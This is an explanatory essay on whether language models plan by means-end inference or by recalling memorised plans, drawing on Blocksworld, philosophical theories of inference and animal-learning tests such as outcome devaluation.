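# Do language-model planners reason from ends to means?

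## What does planning for a goal involve?

Planning, in artificial intelligence, is the task of finding a sequence of actions that turns a given situation into a desired one. Researchers have worked on planning programs since about 1961. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to continue text, but these models can also write plans. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found that the best model they tested solved 245 of 360 tasks modelled on a planning competition, against 234 for the strongest specialised program. That score doesn't show how the model arrives at its plans, and a problem with three blocks shows why the question is hard.

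The problem comes from Blocksworld, a standard toy domain in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. At the start, block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

```
start          goal

                A
C               B
A   B           C
```

The hand can take four actions. Each has preconditions, which must be true before the hand can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The table follows Vanderbilt University's *An early Planner* (2019). A block is "clear" when nothing lies on it and the hand is not holding it.

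| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up x | x is on the table; x is clear; hand is empty | hand holds x | all three preconditions |
| put down x | hand holds x | x is on the table; x is clear; hand is empty | hand holds x |
| stack x on y | hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y; x is clear; hand is empty | both preconditions |
| unstack x from y | x is on y; x is clear; hand is empty | hand holds x; y is clear | all three preconditions |

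Bundy and Zimmer, in *Tutorial 4*, give the solution:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

This is the only six-action plan, and no shorter plan exists. Every block has to move at least once, and each move takes two actions, so a six-action plan moves each block exactly once. Only one order works, because C has to be on the table before B can go on C, and B has to be in place before A can go on top.

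That ordering made the problem famous as the "Sussman anomaly". A program that treats the two halves of the goal as separate jobs gets stuck. If it puts A on B first, it can't move B to C without undoing that work. If it puts B on C first, A is at the bottom of the pile. Bundy and Zimmer note that STRIPS, an early planning program, could not find a plan that interleaves the two jobs. A correct plan does not by itself show that the planner kept the whole goal in mind, because there are quite different ways to arrive at these six lines.

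### Three routes to the same plan

Backward chaining starts from the goal and repeatedly finds what would lead to it. artint.info's *Regression Planning* sets out the rule. Take the set of facts *g* that still have to be true, and choose an action *a* that achieves at least one of them and undoes none. Just before that action, the facts that must hold are

preconditions(*a*) ∪ (*g* \ effects(*a*)),

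that is, whatever the action needs, plus whatever part of *g* it does not itself supply. The procedure stops when every fact in the set is already true. Applied to the tower, it runs as follows.

| Action, starting from the last | What must be true just before it |
|---|---|
| stack A on B | hand holds A; B is clear; B is on C |
| pick up A | A is on the table; A and B are clear; hand is empty; B is on C |
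| stack B on C | hand holds B; A is on the table; A and C are clear |
| pick up B | A and B are on the table; A, B and C are clear; hand is empty |
| put down C | hand holds C; A and B are on the table; A and B are clear |
| unstack C from A | C is on A; A and B are on the table; B and C are clear; hand is empty |

The bottom row matches the starting position exactly, and the left column, read upwards, is the plan. The table omits some dead ends. For example, stacking B on C also achieves part of the goal, so a backward search has to consider it as a possible final action. But just before that action, the hand would have to be holding B while A rests on B, which no sequence of legal moves can produce.

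Forward search starts from the present state instead. At first the hand can only unstack C or pick up B. Each action leads to a new state where other actions are possible, and the search follows these branches until one reaches the goal. Kvarnström (2018), in *The State Space and Forward-Chaining State Space Search*, counts 22 reachable states for three blocks and a hand. Eighteen of them are closer to the start than the finished tower is, so a search that works outwards evenly goes through all eighteen before it reaches the tower and returns the same six actions. Practical programs avoid most of this work with a heuristic, an estimate of how far a state is from the goal. They need one because the number of possible arrangements grows very quickly as blocks are added. Helmert (2026), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, gives 13 arrangements for three blocks and 58,941,091 for ten.

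The remaining method is to remember a recipe. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) describes one that solves every solvable Blocksworld problem: move all the blocks to the table, then build the towers from the bottom up. Here only C has to be moved to the table. B then goes on C and A goes on B, which gives the same six-step plan. A planner can follow this recipe without searching or understanding why C has to move, because the recipe puts every block on the table.

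A model may also recall the answer itself, which is cruder than recalling a method. *Classical Planning* (Russell, 2010), a chapter of a standard textbook, prints this problem with a solution, and Helmert's lecture slides use it with numbers in place of letters. A language model trained on much of the public web has very probably seen both the problem and its answer. Memorised answers cover a rapidly shrinking share of problems as the number of blocks grows, because no collection of texts holds a plan for every pair of arrangements of ten blocks, but the recipe still works. A correct plan for a large, newly made problem is therefore evidence against a memorised answer, though the model may still have used a memorised method.

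The six-line plan is the same whether it comes from backward chaining, forward search or recall, so reading it cannot show which method produced it. The same problem arises when a language model writes a plan.

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests for language models, includes an example in which GPT-4 had to put an orange block on a red one. The red block was on a blue block and had nothing on top of it, so it could have stayed there. GPT-4's plan moved it to the table anyway and used six actions where four would do. The recipe calls for this detour, but a careless search that stopped at the first workable plan might also have made it, so the example is only weak evidence that GPT-4 followed the recipe.

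### Naming the parts

Means-end inference is arriving at an action because it would help bring about a goal, given how actions change the world. Backward chaining and forward search both fit this definition. In backward chaining, the planner unstacks C from A because the hand cannot pick up A until A is clear. In forward search, it chooses to unstack C because the path through that action ended at the tower. Unstacking C is a means even though it puts no block where the goal requires it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) counts fulfilling a precondition as one way of bringing about an end, as registering for a conference is a means to attending it. Plan retrieval is producing a plan by recalling or recombining plans from training, without working out that its steps achieve the goal. How strictly to read "because" is a question for philosophical accounts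 of inference.

The three-block puzzle is a classical planning problem: a starting state, a goal and a set of actions with known preconditions and effects. Any sequence of actions that reaches the goal is a solution. The setting is deliberately tidy. The hand never slips, nothing is hidden, and no one else moves the blocks. Researchers usually write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which divides them between two files. For the tower, the domain file would define the four actions, and the task file would list the three blocks, their starting positions and the goal. Putting down a block looks roughly like this:

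```
(:action put-down
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (holding ?x)
  :effect (and (ontable ?x) (clear ?x) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?x))))
```

A classical planner is a non-neural program that takes such files and searches for a plan. Programmers wrote its search procedure and can read it to see how the planner works.

Checking a plan is separate from finding one. A sound verifier is a program that accepts a plan only if every step is allowed and the goal is reached. For the six-step plan, it would check that C is clear and the hand is empty, update the facts to show the hand holding C, and continue step by step until the tower is finished. It would reject a plan that began with picking up A at the first step, because C is in the way. Corrêa and colleagues ran all their models' plans through a verifier called VAL, so their scores are a reliable count of plans that work.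 VAL doesn't check how a plan was found, so it would accept the recipe's plan as readily as one from backward chaining.

### How a language model writes a plan

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far. The software around it selects one, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This process produces the six-step plan one token at a time, from beginning to end. When the model outputs "unstack", the line about stacking A on B does not yet exist as text.

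The model passes the incoming text through a series of layers, often several dozen, to produce the outgoing probabilities. Each token enters as a long list of numbers, and each layer revises the lists. Part of a layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier positions in the text. When the model is producing the first step of the plan, for instance, attention can draw on the problem's statement that C is on A. The rest of the layer transforms each position's numbers separately. The numbers computed for a given text are the model's activations, as distinct from its weights, which are fixed after training. If a model works out anything about the tower without writing it down, it has to do so in its activations, and this kind of planning is called latent planning.

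Pretraining adjusts the model's weights so that it gives higher probability to the token that comes next in a large body of text. Where the text contains plans, memorising them would help the model predict it, and so would an internal procedure that tracks where each block is. The training objective favours accurate prediction and does not specify a method.

The number of layers does limit how much a model can compute for any one token. In the blocks problem, the first word of the answer matters because the six-step plan starts with "unstack" rather than "pick up". Backward chaining took six rounds to reach unstacking C. A model that answers immediately must either fit comparable work into a single pass through its layers or find the right first word by a method that needs less computation, such as recall.

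A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out its working at length before it answers. Typically, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training adjusts the weights to make the token choices behind successful attempts more likely. The term "reasoning trace" refers to the written working, whether or not it produced the answer. On the three-block problem, the model might list the facts in its trace, try picking up B first, record that A is still stuck under the pile, and go back. Each token in the trace brings another pass through the layers, so the model can do more computation before it answers. Attention lets later passes draw on what earlier ones wrote, much as a person uses scratch paper. Corrêa and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens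 on a single task. Since the reward often depends only on the final answer, a trace that looks like backward chaining may or may not be what produced the plan.

### Inference, recall, or some of each

On one view, language models plan by means-end inference, choosing actions because those actions, given their preconditions and effects, lead to the goal. On another, they only retrieve from their training text, and their plans work because the people who wrote that text had already worked out which actions achieve which goals.

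A model could also combine recall and inference. It might recall the all-to-the-table recipe and then infer from the particular goal that C belongs at the bottom. Or it might use recall in Blocksworld and inference in unfamiliar domains. The traces that Corrêa and colleagues inspected contain both general problem-solving techniques and methods specific to one domain. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often moved every block to the table before building.

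People routinely combine memory with means-end reasoning. In *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments*, van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci (2022) consider someone who wants to open a parcel and remembers that scissors have always worked. This judgment about means and ends rests on memory and requires no theory of how scissors cut tape. If this is a legitimate way to choose a means, then a model that draws on remembered plans may still be doing means-end reasoning with them.

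## What would make a plan an inference?

Someone who remembers that scissors open parcels reaches for the scissors because they will open this one. Means-end inference depends on that "because", and philosophers disagree about how much it requires. Some say the reasoner must recognise that one thought supports another. Others require only the right kind of process inside the system, whether or not the system is aware of it. Most of their examples concern beliefs, such as concluding from last night's rain that the streets are wet, so their standards must be adapted somewhat before they apply to a planner choosing an action, such as unstacking block C.

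Whether a plan works is a separate question from whether the planner inferred it from its end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Pouring from that bottle is a terrible way to make the drink, but the intention to pour fits the person's end and beliefs. Similarly, a planner that believed the hand could lift a block from the bottom of a pile might begin by picking up A. A verifier would reject the plan, even though the planner chose that step to build the tower.

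### Taking one thing to support another

Boghossian's *What is inference?* (2012) set the strictest standard, the taking condition. To infer, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and must draw the conclusion for that reason. Boghossian leaves practical reasoning aside there, but gives an example of it in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018): a person who intends to go to Paris, and believes that going will involve buying a ticket, forms the intention to buy one. In the three-block version, the planner intends to build the tower and believes that it can't do so without unstacking C. It takes this to support unstacking C, and for that reason it forms the intention to do so.

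Boghossian requires this much because he thinks that inference makes one belief the reason for another, that this reason can be good or bad, and that the thinker is answerable for reasoning well or badly. A mere sequence of thoughts has none of these features, even if each thought triggers the next by its content. His example is a gloomy man who, whenever he thinks he is having fun, thinks of all the suffering in the world. The man hasn't inferred the suffering from the fun. A language model might likewise produce "unstack C" after "C is on A" only because such phrases often appear together in its training text.

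On Boghossian's view, machines don't infer, because nobody holds a machine responsible for its reasoning. At most, people blame its designers, builders or users. But this conclusion follows from the sense of "inference" he stipulates. He allows that content-sensitive processes may account for what people call inference in animals and machines, so his conclusion has little bearing on how a language model reaches a plan.

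The taking condition also faces a regress. In a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895, a tortoise accepts two premises but won't draw the conclusion until Achilles adds a third, which states that the conclusion follows from the first two. The tortoise then wants a fourth, and so on without end. Suppose a planner knows that C is on A and that it can't pick up A until A is clear. If it also needs the thought that these facts support unstacking C, and that thought is just one more premise, then it needs another thought, that all three support unstacking C. Each new thought creates the need for another, so the planner never unstacks C.

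Boghossian thinks he can stop the regress at two points. In basic cases, it simply strikes the thinker that the premises support the conclusion, without any inference. Acting on that impression needs no further inference either, just as a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand whenever the ball comes to the left simply hits one when it does. The tennis case is convincing, but by using it Boghossian concedes that a state can guide behaviour without serving as a premise. That makes it less clear why the guiding state has to be a thought about support.

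Critics also complain that the condition over-intellectualises ordinary thinking. People rarely notice themselves judging that one thing supports another, and small children may be unable to make such judgements. Boghossian replies that the judgement can be tacit. A practised phone user no longer recites the steps for unlocking the phone but can recall them when it fails to open, so knowledge of the steps was still guiding what the user did. He conjectures that children grasp the idea of one thing following from another by about age three or four.

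Several philosophers reject or revise the taking condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that takings couldn't account for all the knowledge that people ordinarily credit to inference, and Wright (2012) would drop the condition altogether. *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) replaces it with the demand that an account of inference explain why saying "I'll unstack C to free A, though unstacking C won't free A" is just as odd as saying "it's raining, but I don't believe it". Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, keeps an unreflective form of taking.

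The tacit version is hard to check in a language model. A model that writes "C is on A, so I must unstack C first" could have learned the phrase from people who took the first claim to support the second, without taking it that way itself. If tacit taking is a state that guides the choice of step, we should look for it in the model's activations.

### Following a rule

Broome, in *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, does without a separate thought about support. For him, reasoning is an operation that follows a rule and works on the contents of a person's attitudes, each marked as a belief, an intention or something else. His example is a person who intends to attend a conference, learns that this requires registering in advance, and so comes to intend to register. The same rule applies to the tower:

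- from ⟨A will be on B, and B on C; intention⟩
- and ⟨that won't happen unless I unstack C; belief⟩
- derive ⟨I shall unstack C; intention⟩.

Someone who merely believes that the tower will go up, perhaps because a colleague is building it, has a thought with the same content as someone who intends to build it, but has no reason to touch C. A planner therefore has to distinguish "A is on B" as a goal from "A is on B" as a fact. Classical planners do this by keeping the goal and the present state in separate lists.

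Broome doesn't require the reasoner to be able to state the rule, since people follow rules of grammar that they can't state. The rule can also be fallacious, in which case the person still reasons, but incorrectly. Broome limits his account to conscious reasoning, though he expects that unconscious reasoning exists too.

In a shorter statement of the view, Broome adds that it leaves no room for deviant causes, where one attitude brings about another by the wrong route. For example, the words "A on B and B on C" might trigger a language model's recall of a textbook plan that begins with unstacking C. The goal would then have caused the correct step, but the model wouldn't have derived that step from the goal and the actions. A standard that required only that the goal cause the action would count this as inference.

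### Rules that the system simply runs

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, want a notion of inference that psychologists can use without asking whether the thinker endorses the reasoning. They define a bare inferential transition as a move from one mental representation to another that meets three conditions. First, both representations have parts arranged somewhat like the words of a sentence. Second, the system's architecture embodies a rule, and the first representation fits the rule's "if" side and the second fits its "then" side because of how their parts are arranged. Third, no outside factor is responsible for the move.

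The system doesn't have to represent the rule, so Carroll's regress never starts. In a classical planner, for example, the input files state that the hand can pick up only a clear block, but the instruction to look for an action that supplies a missing fact is part of the program, which runs it without using any further premise.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment as evidence that people make such moves without awareness. Volunteers read a sentence of the form "if p then q" and then saw p for 50 milliseconds, hidden between other images. The flash made q easier to process. Flashing q, from which p doesn't follow, didn't make p easier to process, even though the volunteers had just read both.

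They contrast inference with association. A person who learns that bananas are red will stop inferring that a banana is yellow, whereas an association between bananas and yellow fades only when the person repeatedly encounters one without the other. Suppose someone tells a planner that, in this puzzle, the hand can slide A out from under C and leave C on the table. If the planner had inferred that it must unstack C, it should now drop that requirement, whereas a planner that produced "unstack C" out of habit would continue to do so.

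On this account, going from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" counts as an inference only if the thinker has and uses the further thought that red things are coloured. Likewise, a planner that goes from "C is on A" to "unstack C first" is making an inference only if it represents and uses the fact that the hand can pick up only clear blocks. A built-in routine that goes directly from one to the other doesn't qualify, even if it never fails.

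Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum note that in practical reasoning, someone can want a result and believe that an action will produce it, yet not act because of a competing desire. Someone who wants the tower may also want C to stay where it is. Desires can't override rules in the architecture in this way. Bare inferential transitions could therefore take a planner to the conclusion that unstacking C leads to the tower, but the decision to unstack it would not be a transition of that kind.

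It is also unclear whether language models have representations in the right format. Their text has sentence-like parts, but their activations are lists of numbers. Millière and Buckner (2026) leave this question open in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, even for a small network that learned to trace variables through computer programs using the same method whatever the variables were.

### The same procedure for any content

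Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, distinguishes content-specific steps from non-content-specific ones, and the distinction doesn't depend on format. A step is content-specific if it gives good results only because of the particular contents it connects. Going straight from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" works because dogs bark, so the step is no use for parrots. A non-content-specific step works in the same way whatever it is about. "All sparrows fly, Abe is a sparrow, therefore Abe flies" is equally valid if we replace sparrows with robins.

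In the blocks problem, a learned habit of answering "C is on A" with "unstack C" is content-specific, while backward chaining is not, because the same procedure works for any goal. The recipe that moves every block to the table falls somewhere in between, because it works for any number of blocks with any names but not for problems about parcels. Anyone who claims that a procedure is general should therefore specify which contents it works for.

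Human reasoning isn't completely general either. Millière and Buckner give the example of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. People do better when the cards concern underage drinkers than when they show letters. It would be odd to conclude from this that people don't reason, so inference must be compatible with some dependence on content.

Shea's distinction doesn't by itself separate inference from recall. He discusses game-playing programs that store each situation they meet, along with the action taken and the reward that followed. In a new situation, such a program finds similar ones in memory and averages their rewards to estimate the value of each action. It does the same calculation whatever the memories contain, so the computation is non-content-specific. But it needs no representation of how actions change the world, so Shea treats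 reasoning with a model of the environment as a further step. Similarly, a language model with a fully general method for finding the most similar plan in its training text would still be retrieving plans.

A network could also plan narrowly and still reason from ends to means. If it had only ever dealt with blocks, it might represent what each move does and work out the steps from that, using mechanisms that were useless for anything else. Its reason for unstacking C would still be to build the tower.

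### How little is enough?

Buckner proposes a still lower standard, designed for animals. *Do animals think rationally?* (2017), a University of Houston news item, reports that he aims to show animals are rational in a distinctive way, without language. Millière and Buckner explain that, under this standard, practical inference needs neither sentence-like representations nor logical rules. An animal can classify its situation by its similarity to others, using something like a mental map, and follow rules of thumb that suit its environment. A language model would meet this standard if it applied general, structure-sensitive procedures to its internal lists of numbers, and those procedures did more than activate memorised responses.

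An example that Boghossian borrows from the philosopher Hilary Kornblith illustrates what the bound is meant to capture. A nesting piping plover pretends to have a broken wing, which draws predators away from the nest, but it stops doing this for a particular intruder once experience has shown that intruder to be harmless. A frog, by contrast, will keep snapping up rolling pellets of birdshot as if they were flies. Kornblith counts the plover as reasoning, but Boghossian doesn't because he doubts that the bird could have chosen otherwise.

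A planner at this level might recognise a starting position in which a block it needs is buried, and respond by uncovering that block. It wouldn't have to work through all six steps. The lower bound does exclude a lookup table. For the 13 arrangements of three blocks, a table of 169 entries could list a first move for every pairing of a start with a completely specified goal, but using it would involve no procedure that extended to a fourth block.

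The all-to-the-table recipe is harder to exclude because it responds to how the blocks are arranged and extends to new cases. But suppose the goal is only to have B on C. Nothing is on C, so the hand can pick up B and stack it there in two actions. A planner that follows the recipe will still begin by taking C off A. For the original tower, a planner that works from the goal makes the same first move, but the recipe planner makes it under either goal. Structure-sensitivity may be the right minimum for calling a process inference in general, but means-end inference also needs the step to depend on what the goal requires.

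Some philosophers would stop looking for a single threshold. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) describes a continuum from merely causal transitions to conscious inference in language, and Newen and Sreckovic, in *Rethinking Inference*, propose a model with several dimensions. Using several dimensions seems right for language models, which might do well on one and badly on another.

### Whose goal is it?

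A person who plans usually wants the result, whereas a language model typically gets its goal from a prompt and may get the opposite goal from the next one.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether systems like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires and intentions. They say that nearly every theory explains these states by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. Drawing on studies of activations, they argue confidently that language models have internal states that carry information about the world and help to cause the output. They reach no firm verdict on dispositions. The crucial issue is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting a goal, and they find behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

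So a model might represent the tower as the goal of the present problem without wanting it. Millière and Buckner report a similar distinction by the philosopher Patrick Butlin. Butlin counts a system as an agent if it can learn to select actions that help achieve a goal over several steps, and many systems built on language models arguably qualify. To have desires, a system must also use its goals in practical reasoning and acquire a coherent set of them through learning. Most current systems don't meet this second standard because they get their goals from their designers.

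Following instructions doesn't by itself disqualify language models from reasoning from ends to means. A builder who puts up whatever the customer orders is pursuing an end that somebody else chose, and clearly reasons about means. But the builder also has a lasting intention to do the job, which survives a setback, and other aims that might lead to a refusal. Training could give a model something comparable, such as a stable tendency to complete the tasks people set. Building the tower would then be a goal supplied by the user that serves a more lasting one. Whether any model has such a tendency is an empirical question that a single plan for three blocks doesn't help answer.

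Reasoning about means doesn't require wanting the end. A crime novelist can work out how a character would rob a bank. The novelist's reasoning is what Broome calls theoretical, because it ends in a belief about what would work, whereas a robber's would be practical, because it ends in an intention. A language model that answers a planning puzzle about blocks may be in the novelist's position, since it describes the steps without moving any blocks.

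In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan describes instrumental reasoning as starting from an intended end and a belief that some action would help to bring it about, and finishing with an intention to do the action in order to bring the end about. Ownership adds that final intention. On Sylvan's narrow idea of a means, going to the park puts a person in a position to fly a kite but isn't a means of flying it. By that standard, unstacking C might only clear the way for building. The Stanford Encyclopedia's broader usage suits planning better, because many steps in a plan are there only to fulfil the preconditions of later ones.

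### Three grades of means-end inference

The disagreements leave three things that are worth asking of a planner separately.

| Grade | What the system does | With the three blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Means from a represented goal | It represents the goal and what actions need and change, and works out steps from these | It unstacks C because, given how it represents the actions, the tower requires it |
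| 2. A general procedure | It works out steps in the same way whatever the goal and actions are about | It would do as well if the blocks were parcels or had nonsense names |
| 3. An agent's own end | It holds the end and takes the means to serve it | It intends the tower, unstacks C in order to build it, and looks for another way if something goes wrong |

Grade 1 is the minimum for means-end inference. It requires, following Broome, that the step come from the contents of the goal and of what the system represents about actions, but it does not require consciousness or intention. Grade 2 adds Shea's generality, which is a matter of degree, without requiring the sentence-like format that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum do. Grade 3 adds the condition, emphasized by Boghossian and Sylvan, that the system take its premises to support its conclusion, though it can do so tacitly or unreflectively.

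A classical planner reaches grade 2 because it runs the same search on any problem written in PDDL, though nobody thinks it wants the tower. The plover may acquire the parts of means-end reasoning in a different order, starting with ends of its own and very few ways of pursuing them. A model that recalls the textbook's six lines reaches none of the grades, even if it reliably builds the tower.

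## Which tests could tell inference from recall?

The textbook's six lines solve only one problem. A tester can change the problem so that those lines no longer work, and see whether the planner's answer changes correctly. The table gives five such changes to the three-block puzzle.

| Change | A planner that works from the goal | A planner that recites the six lines |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is now just C on B | Unstacks C from A and stacks it on B | Builds the old tower, with C at the bottom |
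| "Unstack" now leaves the block on the table, not in the hand | Leaves out "put down C" and needs five actions | Fails at step 2, because the hand is empty |
| Every name becomes nonsense | Gives the same six steps under the new names | Has no matching text to recite |
| Seven more blocks join the problem | Gives a longer plan, perhaps with slips | Has no plan for ten blocks |
| The table has room for only two blocks | Reports that no plan exists | Tries to put C down where there is no room |

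A real retriever would be less rigid than this. With three blocks, there are so few possible goals that training text could easily contain a plan for each. The recipe of moving every block to the table and then building the goal stacks also works for new goals, and a tester who checks only whether plans work will miss its needless moves.

A changed rule is harder to handle from memory, because most text about Blocksworld gives the usual rules. But a model could recall the six lines and delete the second because it no longer fits. The deletion takes a small inference about one step, while the other five still come from memory.

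Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, explains that giving a planning problem nonsense names should make a stored plan harder to retrieve, while classical planners can still solve the problem easily. GPT-4 did far worse after renaming, which is consistent with retrieval, though people also reason less well about unfamiliar material. A model could also pass by recall if it matched the action "sing", which needs a "damp" object and an "idle" hand, to picking up a block, and then translated the problem back into Blocksworld. Published renamings also end up in later training text. Kambhampati compares this to the interview question about why manhole covers are round, which may once have shown how candidates think but now mostly shows who has studied the question bank.

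Adding blocks to a Blocksworld problem makes recall harder by more than it makes planning harder. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that the number of states grows factorially with the number of blocks, while the shortest solution grows only about linearly. But lower scores on longer problems don't show that a model relied on recall, because a planner that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 94% of six-step plans but only 37% of hundred-step plans.

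The crowded table makes the original tower impossible. The hand can move C back and forth between the tops of A and B, or put the remaining block on top of C, but it can never get C to the bottom. It can reach only four arrangements, so a forward search can try them all and establish that there is no plan. Planning texts mostly print problems that have solutions, so a retriever would probably offer a plan anyway. But it might correctly answer that there is none if it has learned that an odd restriction often signals a trick question. A tester can guard against this by adding a nearly identical problem that has a solution, such as one where the table has room for three blocks. In larger problems, a planner that reasons may also fail, because ruling out every plan can take a very long search.

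### Two tests from animal learning

Psychologists faced a similar problem with rats. A rat may press a lever because it wants the food and has learned that pressing produces it, or because past rewards have made pressing a habit. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, argue that explaining an action by an animal's goals requires experimental evidence that the action depends on a desire for the outcome and a belief that the action causes it. Two relevant tests are outcome devaluation, which changes the desire, and contingency degradation, which changes whether the action causes the outcome.

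*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the first devaluation experiment of this kind, which Adams and Dickinson reported in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. For one group, the experimenters then paired the pellets with injections that made the rats ill, until the rats ate fewer pellets. A comparison group received the pellets and the injections at separate times. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered pellets, the first group pressed less than the comparison group. Pressing the lever had never brought these rats a pellet they disliked, so the habit itself had had no chance to weaken. The natural explanation is that they combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the pellets.

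A tester should check every step of a plan, because the last step may respond to the goal even when earlier ones don't. Balleine and colleagues saw this pattern in sixteen thirsty rats trained to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. Half the rats were given an injection that made them ill straight after drinking the sugar water. The others were injected six hours later, which didn't put them off it. The next day, the rats injected straight after drinking performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. In a further experiment, the first action declined too once the rats had tasted the sugar water again.

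Contingency degradation leaves the food as attractive as before but makes the action pointless. Once the rat has learned to press for pellets, the experimenter also delivers pellets when it hasn't pressed. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the standard measure of how much an action matters:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action).

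If a rat gets a pellet half the time whether or not it presses a lever, then ΔP, the difference pressing makes to the probability of a pellet, is zero, and a rat that presses to get pellets should stop. The study's title indicates that people can know how an action relates to its outcome without acting on that knowledge. Asking a planner whether a step matters therefore can't replace examining its plan.

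Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that failed a harsher version of this test. It had learned to peck at a visual signal that came before food, and the experimenters then arranged for each peck to cancel the food. The pecking died out, so food followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking.

### Trying the tests on language models

Devaluation can also be done verbally, without food. *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning* describes a task in which people learn that tilting a vending machine left or right produces different outcomes. The experimenter then tells them that one outcome is now worth fewer credits, and they keep choosing without feedback. A tester could similarly prompt a language model with many examples in which unstacking C earns a red token and picking up B earns a blue one, then tell it that red tokens are worthless and ask for the next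 move.

To test contingency degradation, an experimenter could tell the model in the prompt that a second hand will move C to the table whatever the planner does. A will then be clear whether or not the planner acts, so ΔP for unstacking C is 1 − 1 = 0, and the plan should omit its first two steps. However, a model might pass either test by imitation, since its training text contains many examples of people who stop doing something once they hear that it makes no difference.

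Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) ran something close to a devaluation test in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*. In one of their text worlds, room 1 leads through room 3 to $10 in room 5, and room 2 leads through room 4 to $50 in room 6. The prompt then either raises the prize in room 5 to $100 or changes the connections so that room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 leads to room 5. Either change makes room 1 the best first choice instead of room 2. Across several worlds, GPT-4 averaged 0.67 out of 1 when the prizes changed and 0.60 when the connections changed. Random guessing in the six-room world would be right half the time.

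Momennejad and colleagues suspected that even the successes relied on remembered routes. In small worlds, the prompt gave each route in full, so the model had to change only one step. In larger worlds, the prompt listed single connections, and GPT-4 at its least random setting failed all 30 runs of one task that required a route to a neighbouring cluster of rooms. The models are now old, so the test design is more interesting than the scores.

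Swapping the doors is a better test than changing the prize. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a learner that stores predictions of which states will follow from each starting point. If the prize in room 5 goes up, this learner can choose correctly without working out a route, by combining the new prize with its stored prediction that room 1 leads there. Swapping the doors makes that prediction wrong, so the learner can't rely on it.

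*CogBench* (2024) gives language models the two-step task, which also separates planning from habit. Each first choice leads to its usual second stage 70% of the time and to the other one otherwise. If an unusual transition leads to treasure, habit favours repeating the first choice, whereas a planner that knows the odds should switch to the other first choice, because it leads to that second stage more often.

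Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the closest test to contingency degradation in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small reasoning model, move through mazes drawn in text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. Another maze had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and the model collected that key 67.3% of the time.

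Most runs without a door therefore passed, and the failures look like the result of an association between keys and picking things up. But the prompt explained what keys are for, which may have suggested that this one mattered. Unlike the rats, the model hadn't first learned through experience that the key worked. The same model did equally well when the experimenters swapped the start and the goal, which is hard to explain by memorised paths through particular mazes.

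*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests whether a model works for an outcome of its own. It gave seven models pairs of identical writing and translation tasks that differed only in what success would bring about, such as how many lives it would save. The model preferred one outcome in each pair to the other. Judges who couldn't see the stakes compared the results, and the study reports a gap between the models' preferences and their behaviour. The finding is evidence about grade 3, having an end of one's own, more than about whether a model can work out means to a goal that someone else sets.

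*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes a maze in which the only reward is an intervention on the model's activations, positive when the model lands on gold and negative when it lands on mould. If the experimenters later reverse the two, the model should start to seek mould. Keeping the reward out of the text prevents the model from imitating a story about rewards. But a habit learner could also pass by relearning its moves from the reversed signals, which the rats in the devaluation experiment had no chance to do.

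### Could a big enough table pass?

A system that doesn't plan can sometimes do well on a planning test. *What can associative learning do for planning?* simulated an animal that learns only by association, and the simulated animal reproduced the main patterns in experiments that had seemed to show that orangutans, bonobos and ravens plan.

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case of this worry, a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length. It would pass any conversation test of that length by looking up what to say, without thinking. Similarly, the tests above contain a finite number of problems, so a table that stores a plan for each combination of start, goal and rules would pass them all.

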